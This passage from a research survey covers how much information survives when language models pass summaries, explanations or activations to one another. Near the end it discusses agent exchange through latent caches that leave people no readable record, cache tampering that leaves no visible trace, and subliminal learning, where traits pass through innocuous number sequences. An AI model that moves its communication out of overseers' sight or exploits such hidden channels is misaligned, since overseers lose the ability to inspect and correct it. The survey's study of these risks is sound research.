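Examples might convey what a definition can't, so Spangher and colleagues added four labeled texts to the definitions of 449 concepts, including all 65 that level off. Recovery rose by only 0.005 to 0.007 bits for three of the larger models and fell slightly for the other four. More than 40 concepts improved by more than the noise with Llama 3.3 70B, and about as many did with Qwen 2.5 14B. Only four improved with both, about the number expected by chance.

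They also let the receiver pass on examples instead of writing a prompt. The table gives the average recovery in bits for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the receiver passes on | The 65 that level off | 65 matched concepts | All 449 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written rule | 0.076 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| Four labeled texts of its choice | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.030 |
| All 30 labeled texts | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.036 |
| Four texts with scrambled labels | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.025 |

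The written rule did best in every column. Most of what the four examples conveyed didn't depend on their labels, since scrambling the labels left 0.025 of the 0.030 bits. This is a weak test of Polanyi's idea, though, because an apprentice sees far more than 30 examples and has a teacher who corrects mistakes.

These experiments start from the sender's labels, so other information in the sender's activations, such as how close a text was to the borderline, counts only if it changes a label. Recovery therefore measures how well a rule can be put into words, not how much of the information in an activation can be expressed that way.

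### Summaries that one model writes for another

Many AI systems use a small model to summarize long documents and a larger one to answer questions from the summaries. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, estimated how much information such a summary contains about its document. Suppose there are $N$ documents and $z_i$ is a summary of document $x_i$. The estimate compares the probability of writing $z_i$ from $x_i$ with the average probability of writing it from any of the $N$ documents:

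$$\hat I = \text{average of}\ \log_2 \frac{p(z_i \mid x_i)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} p(z_i \mid x_l)}$$

A summary scores zero if it would be equally likely for every document, and it scores the maximum, $\log_2 N$ bits, if it could come from only one of the $N$ documents. With 16 documents, the maximum is 4 bits, however long and detailed the summary is.

The estimate therefore measures how well a summary identifies its document. A summary that contained only a patient's name might score all 4 bits yet be useless to a reader who needs the patient's diagnosis. NLA descriptions have a similar weakness because they can identify the right conversation but get its details wrong. He et al. have the summarizer read the question first, which makes a useless summary less likely but doesn't change what the estimate measures.

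The estimate still tracks usefulness fairly well. On web pages, summaries with more information made it easier for another model to predict text, with a correlation of −0.84 between information and prediction error. Larger models also wrote denser summaries. Qwen 2.5 7B conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as the 1.5B version, and answers based on its summaries were 1.6 times as accurate. But the 1.5B version's summaries were 4.6 times as long, so each 7B summary contained only about 1.2 times as much information. Some of the largest models reached the maximum score, so the estimate can't show any further improvement for them.

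In these systems, improving the writer helped more than improving the reader. On questions about medical records, replacing a summarizer of about 1 billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%, while replacing a 70-billion-parameter reader with a 405-billion-parameter one raised it by at most 12%. Both readers were already large, so a better reader might matter more in a system that starts with a small one.

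With the best summaries, which came from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the medical questions was 4 percentage points higher than when GPT-4o read the full records. The summaries probably made the relevant part easier to find, so the loss of usable information between document and summary would be negative here.

When a summary caused an error, it contained a wrong answer in 36% of cases, no answer in 33%, and too few details in 30%. A wrong answer doesn't lower the information estimate as long as the summary still identifies the right document.

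Models from the same family have more of a codebook in common, but neither He and colleagues nor Spangher and colleagues found that they recover more from each other's messages. Spangher and colleagues tested this by giving prompts written by a Llama and a Qwen model to nine models from the two families. These results don't rule out an advantage for exact copies, because models in a family differ in size and sometimes in training.

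### Explanations that help a reader predict behavior

An explanation of how a model makes decisions should help a reader predict its next decision. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) applied this test to descriptions of how pairs of classifiers differ. The classifiers in each pair were about equally accurate but disagreed on 15% to 30% of cases. A language model read a sample of their outputs and described the differences. A second language model read the description, some new cases and one classifier's outputs on those cases, then predicted the other classifier's outputs.

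For pairs of decision trees that disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases, the predictions were up to 80% accurate, but a reader who ignored the description and copied the first classifier's outputs would be right 75% to 80% of the time. The cases where the classifiers disagree are more informative, because copying always fails there. For one set of logistic regressions, the best descriptions gave 64% accuracy on those cases, but only 83% on the cases where the classifiers agreed and copying would have been 100% accurate. Adding the structure of the decision trees raised overall accuracy to 90%, which copying can't explain.

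A language model may also predict another model's answers well because it can do the task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) tested readers that had only a description of the task and the names of the possible labels, with no explanations or examples of the model's behavior. On several datasets, their agreement with the model they were predicting was above 0.7. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well readers do when they have no explanations, though the paper notes that this doesn't prove readers ignore explanations when they have them.

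Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) included such a baseline in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure, *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG), is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest rise possible, which is the same form as the gain in Denamganaï's lineups. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

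Explanations from every model helped, with an NSG of 11% to 37% and a rise in accuracy of 4 to 11 percentage points. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made a similar comparison with human readers as well as models and also found that explanations can help. They report the plain difference in accuracy, which has to be small when readers already predict well without an explanation. NSG corrects for this by dividing the difference by the room for improvement.

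In 5% to 15% of Mayne and colleagues' cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading a model's explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoids taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

No predictor can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently, but this inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen 3 32B, the measured NSG was 36%, while a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach 78%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 35% and 91%.

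To find out whether the explanations contained anything that only their writer knew, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell, but only slightly:

| Writer of the original answer | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
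| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from reasons that another capable model could have supplied. The remaining 2 to 4 points are evidence that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack. Ashuach and colleagues found a similarly small advantage for probes on a model's own activations over probes on another model's. Written reasoning may account for some of the advantage, since a model's explanation can draw on the reasoning it wrote before answering. But the Gemma models wrote no separate reasoning and still had a small advantage.

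### What a model's wording tells people about its confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. They measured each model's confidence from its output probabilities. Participants read the question, the answer and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

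*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measured as an AUC:

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The output probabilities contained a useful warning about wrong answers, but little of it reached the readers. They were also poorly *calibrated*, meaning that their confidence didn't match how often the answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues sorted the answers into groups by confidence and averaged the mismatch:

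$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. If readers were 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them were right, that group's error would be 30 percentage points. Readers had a much larger error than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers trusted the answers too much.

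In a second experiment, the models' explanations varied in length and opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers adjusted their confidence to match these phrases. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when they read only the answer and the phrase. Both figures are close to chance partly because the researchers varied the phrases regardless of the model's confidence.

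Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where the phrase matched the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' discrimination and calibration both improved, though they generally remained less well calibrated than the models. Much of the original loss therefore arose because the usual explanations did not express the model's confidence. The missing information would have fit in a short phrase, since a choice among three phrases carries at most 1.6 bits.

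On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after reading the model's. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped them know when to doubt its answer, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. Most participants lacked expert knowledge of the subjects, so they had little basis for choosing a better answer.

The models in these experiments are old, but newer ones are still overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, although reasoning models give more nuanced estimates. Even a reader who understood such a model's confidence perfectly would trust its answers too much if they adopted that confidence.

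## Sending activations instead of words

A receiver that is itself a language model doesn't have to rely on words, because engineers can copy the sender's activations straight into its computation. If words lose usable information, the receiver should do better with the activations than with a message, and the difference would estimate the loss:

$$\hat L(Y) = I_{\text{receiver}}(H \to Y) - I_{\text{receiver}}(M \to Y)$$

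The earlier definition compared a probe with a receiver. Here both terms come from the same receiver, so the estimate includes only information that a language model can use. In practice, researchers report the difference as accuracy rather than bits.

### Inserting one activation

*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) transfers a single vector from a sender model to a receiver model. The sender processes its prompt up to layer 26, and the program records the activation at the last token. The receiver processes its own prompt up to the same layer, and the program replaces the activation at its last token with the sender's. The receiver then runs its remaining layers and writes an answer.

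In one game, the sender reads "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and the receiver has to name the country Alice is in. In another, the sender reads company news and the receiver chooses an investment. Sender and receiver are copies of the same Llama model:

| What the receiver gets | Countries, 3B | Countries, 8B | Investments, 3B | Investments, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 2% | 38.6% | 54.3% |
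| A written message | 69% | 77% | 74.3% | 85.7% |
| The sender's activation | 78% | 83% | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| The sender's whole prompt | 84% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

The activation did better than the message every time, but the country game has only 100 prompts, so differences of 6 to 9 points could be due to chance. Ramesh and Li also tried 900 pairs of layers on these two games and found that layer 26 was roughly the best, which biases the comparison toward the activation.

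The last row matters most for the inference. The sender could have conveyed more in words than the activation did by copying out its whole prompt, so the loss came from the message it wrote instead.

Ramesh and Li also tested a 3B sender with an 8B receiver on seven benchmarks. Both models read the same question, so two copies of one model would have had identical activations and nothing to exchange. Sending an activation scored higher than a two-round written debate on five benchmarks, the same on one, and lower on school arithmetic (64% versus 75%), with less than a quarter of the computation. But the 8B model alone scored 20% on four-option law questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the improvement may come from answering in the required format.

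### Translating the attention cache

Later designs send far more than one vector. For every token a model reads, each layer computes a *key* and a *value*. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens to draw on and takes the content from their values. The program stores both in a *key-value cache* to avoid computing them again.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, built a system, C2C, that combines the caches of two different models:

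1. Both models read the same question, and each builds its own cache.
2. The program matches up their tokens and their layers, starting from the last layer of each.
3. At each layer, a trained network called a fuser reads both caches and computes a correction.
4. A learned gate determines whether to add that correction to the receiver's cache.
5. The receiver writes its answer from the corrected cache.

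Training adjusts only the fuser and leaves both language models fixed. It uses 500,000 general examples to make the receiver more likely to produce the reference responses. In the text version, the sender writes an analysis of the question and the receiver reads it before answering.

With Qwen 3 0.6B as the receiver and Qwen 2.5 0.5B as the sender, C2C took 0.4 seconds per question on one benchmark, against 1.6 for text. It was also more accurate. These are averages over four multiple-choice benchmarks:

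| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after ordinary fine-tuning | 41.5% |
| Receiver with the sender's text | 42.6% |
| Receiver fused with a cache from its own model | 46.4% |
| Receiver fused with the sender's cache | 48.0% |

The setup in the fourth row uses no second model, yet it beats text by 3.8 points. So about 70% of C2C's advantage over text requires no information from the sender. Fu and colleagues emphasize the remaining 1.5 points, which they attribute to the sender's different understanding of the question.

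### Agents that share a working memory

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, removed words from the agents' reasoning as well as from their messages. Their system, LatentMAS, runs copies of one model in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. An agent takes its last-layer activation, converts it with a fixed matrix to resemble an ordinary input vector, and feeds it back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. It repeats this for up to 80 steps.

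The program then puts the agent's entire cache, including the prompt and these "latent thoughts", in front of the next agent's cache. Only the solver generates text, and the method requires no training.

Zou and colleagues report average gains over text of 2.8% when the agents work in sequence and 4.6% when specialists report to a summarizer, at about four times the speed. Individual results vary. When Qwen 3 8B agents worked in sequence, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 74.6% on a programming benchmark but fell from 94.6% to 94.4% on science questions. A gain of 3.4 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition amounts to one problem out of 30.

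They describe the transfer as lossless. Under their theorem, an agent given the cache produces the same output as one given the previous agent's vectors as direct input. This guarantees that the vectors reach the receiver intact, but not that they contain anything useful or that the receiver uses it. The comparison with text changes how the agents reason as well as how they communicate, so it can't isolate the effect of communication.

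### Sending the wrong cache

One way to test whether a receiver uses a message is to give it a message about a different question. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, define two gains from the receiver's accuracy $A$:

$$G = A_{\text{matched}} - A_{\text{alone}}, \qquad P = A_{\text{matched}} - A_{\text{mismatched}}$$

$G$ is the benefit of the whole system, and $P$ is the benefit of getting the right message. For C2C on a set of general-knowledge questions, $G$ was 12.3 points and $P$ was −0.5, so a cache from an unrelated question worked just as well. Using better senders, with up to 8 billion parameters, raised the sender's own accuracy by 29.9 points but the system's by only 3.5. When Wu and colleagues trained new fusers by the original recipe, the difference between right and wrong caches was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 13 of 20 tests and at most a few points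 in the other seven.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran the same kind of test on LatentMAS. With Qwen 3 8B, accuracy on school arithmetic was 93.7% whether the cache came from the same question or a different one. On medical questions, accuracy was 75.2% with the matching cache and 74.8% with a mismatched one, but a cache filled with zeros lowered it by 14.7 points. The receiver seems to need a well-formed cache, whichever question it comes from. Across seven combinations of Qwen 3 model and benchmark, the paper rules out a benefit from the matching cache as large as 2.8 points, the average gain that Zou and colleagues claim. One combination showed a benefit of 1.5 points.

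The cache's content may matter more on harder problems. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found that LatentMAS raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 4B on competition mathematics by 15 points. A gain of 8.3 points remained when the cache came from another problem, so the other 6.7 depended on having the right cache. The test had only 60 problems, so the plausible range for the 6.7-point gain is 0.4 to 12.5.

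In all of these benchmarks, the receiver could work out the answer by itself. Cheng and colleagues also gave the sender four made-up facts, such as which invented name goes with which invented word, and asked the receiver about one of them. LatentMAS with Qwen 3 8B answered correctly every time, but only 23% to 25% of the time when the sender's cache held irrelevant facts. When the cache came from another example, about 64% of the answers matched that example's facts, so the receiver was clearly using the cache. The receiver also scored 100% when the facts appeared word for word in its prompt, so text lost nothing that activations could have recovered.

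Other systems did worse on the same test. C2C scored 23% whether it received the right cache or the wrong one, though Fu and colleagues designed it for two models that read the same text. KVComm, which sends only some of the layers, scored 32% with the right cache and 23% with the wrong one. Cheng and colleagues could not get LatentMAS to work at all with Llama 3.2 3B, although Zou and colleagues had included Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters in their tests.

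### Systems in which the message matters

Wu and colleagues designed their system, Draft-KV, so that the receiver would depend on the message. The sender drafts an answer, and the interface sends the keys and values computed over the draft instead of those for the question. In the first stage of training, the receiver has to reproduce a text from these vectors alone. Later stages train it to answer questions, with a penalty if a mismatched message does much harm. The interface has 1.05 million trainable parameters, 348 times fewer than C2C.

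A Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters scored 78.0% on the general-knowledge questions when it received messages from Qwen 3 8B. It scored 36.4% with mismatched messages and 37.5% alone. Sending the same draft as text instead of activations lowered scores in 33 of 35 settings, by an average of 5.85 points.

This is strong evidence of communication, but weaker evidence that words lose information. The sender was told to end its draft with its chosen option, so the text already contained its answer. Much of the 5.85 points probably reflects how badly a very small model reads a draft, rather than information missing from the draft. The interface also had training that the text reader did not.

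Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, studied models that each hold part of the evidence for a question. Their trained translator, XKV, reads the sender's and receiver's caches before computing what to add to the receiver's. Across 45 settings, its average score was 52.4, compared with 48.9 for text, and it ran 6.8 times faster. Text did better on one of the five datasets, QASC. For example, when Qwen sent to Gemma, accuracy on QASC was 65.8% with text and 55.1% with XKV.

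*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that removing, mismatching or replacing the hidden message changed a fixed receiver's output as predicted. The best time to send a message depended on the task. One late transfer worked best when each agent could process its own evidence separately, but two exchanges were needed when one agent's work depended on an earlier message from the other.

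### What a clean comparison needs

An advantage over text estimates the codification loss only if the two receivers differ in nothing except the form of the message. Between them, these studies include most of the necessary controls:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Studies that include it |
|---|---|---|
| A message about another question | The interface helps whatever it carries | Wu and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues; Zhang and Emu |
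| A message from the receiver's own model | Extra computation helps | Fu and colleagues; Zhang and Emu |
| Fine-tuning without a sender | Extra training helps | Fu and colleagues |
| The same content as text | The written message was poor | Wu and colleagues; Ramesh and Li; Cheng and colleagues |
| Facts that only the sender has | The receiver can manage alone | Ramesh and Li; Cheng and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |

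The main weakness in the evidence is that C2C, Draft-KV and XKV all compare a trained interface with an unmodified model that reads text. A fair test would also train the text-reading model to answer from the sender's messages, using the same examples.

A mismatched message is also an imperfect baseline, because it can mislead the model. In the test with invented facts, Qwen 3 8B scored about 11% with facts from another example and 24% with irrelevant ones. Subtracting the 11% from the score with the right message would exaggerate how much that message contributed.

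The text baseline needs to be chosen as carefully as the interface. For simple questions, *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a demanding baseline in which the receiver gets the sender's original prompt unchanged. A short summary is much easier to beat, because activations can carry information that the summary left out. When the receiver has the full prompt, any remaining advantage measures the value of computation the sender has already done.

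### Why the models have to match

Copies of one model arrange their activations in the same way, so one copy can use another's cache directly. In different models, the same direction can stand for different things, even when the vectors have the same number of dimensions. The models may also split text into different tokens or record word positions differently.

Fu and colleagues found that the caches of two Qwen 3 models of different sizes lay far apart until a trained network translated one into the other's space. But when they replaced the receiver's own cache with the translated one, average accuracy was 20.7%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Adding the translation to the receiver's cache instead raised accuracy to 44.9%, and learned gates raised it further to 48.0%.

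Ramesh and Li moved single activations between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models without translating them. They suggest that replacing only the last token's activation disturbs the receiving model very little. Sending an activation from an unrelated question would help show how much of the receiving model's gain came from the activation's content.

Sending a cache saves the time needed to write and reread a message, but the cache is much larger. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of 18 methods, gives the condition for saving time overall:

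$$t_{\text{saved}} > t_{\text{setup}} + \frac{\text{size}}{\text{bandwidth}} + t_{\text{align}} + t_{\text{inject}}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, a cache stored at 16 bits takes up 128 kilobytes per token. A 1,000-token prompt produces about 131 megabytes, which takes around a second to send over a one-gigabit connection, while the text itself is only a few kilobytes. Sharing caches is more practical on a single machine. *Think Before You Speak* (2026), which combines caches without training, reports that the receiver produced its first token up to 12.2 times sooner than with text.

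### What people can no longer read

When agents exchange written messages, people have a record to inspect if something goes wrong, though it may be incomplete or misleading. A cache offers no readable record. The survey *Beyond tokens* warns that outdated or malicious vectors could affect later answers without a visible trace, and that checking only the text can miss tampering with the cache.

Fu and colleagues suggest that exchanging caches could improve privacy, since no explicit text passes between the models. That protection may be weak, because Nikolaou and colleagues recovered exact prompts from a model's activations, and a cache is computed from those activations.

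Some designs keep part of the exchange readable. *HyLaT* (2026) combines written messages with vectors but acknowledges that the vectors remain hard to decode. Zou and colleagues added a debugging mode that converts latent thoughts into text. Like an NLA's description, that text can sound plausible and still be wrong.

### Messages rewritten in a chain

When each agent sees only the previous agent's text, errors can build up. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested this by having models translate texts back and forth between English and languages such as French and Thai. Longer chains distorted the texts more, and adding languages or models often made this worse. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) used a similar chain, borrowed from research on how stories change as people retell them.

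Small losses compound when a text is rewritten repeatedly. If each rewrite preserves a share $r$ of the remaining facts, the share left after $n$ rewrites is $r^n$. For example, keeping 95% at each step would leave about 60% after ten steps. The loss per step may vary, because the first rewrite may remove the most fragile details and leave a text that is easier to preserve.

The amount of information lost at each step also depends on which models write and read the text. A model that is strong in the subject may correct an earlier mistake, while one that is weak in Thai may add new ones. LatentMAS avoids repeated rewriting because each agent adds to the cache it receives.

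### Traits that the text never states

Text can also transmit something that no ordinary reader would find in it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", which contained no references to cats. A student model fine-tuned on these sequences sometimes acquired the obsession, naming the cat as its favorite animal and writing replies such as "Purrfect!"

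The student starts from the same base model as the teacher. A plausible explanation is that their weights are arranged alike, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves the student towards the teacher's other tendencies. A person or an unrelated model may get no usable information about cats from the same numbers. The information reaches the student through changes to its weights during training, so the student doesn't decode a message in the usual sense.

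Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen 2.5 7B. Later researchers reported it in Gemma 3 4B. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights. It covers only open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so whether the same explanation applies to the GPT results is unclear.
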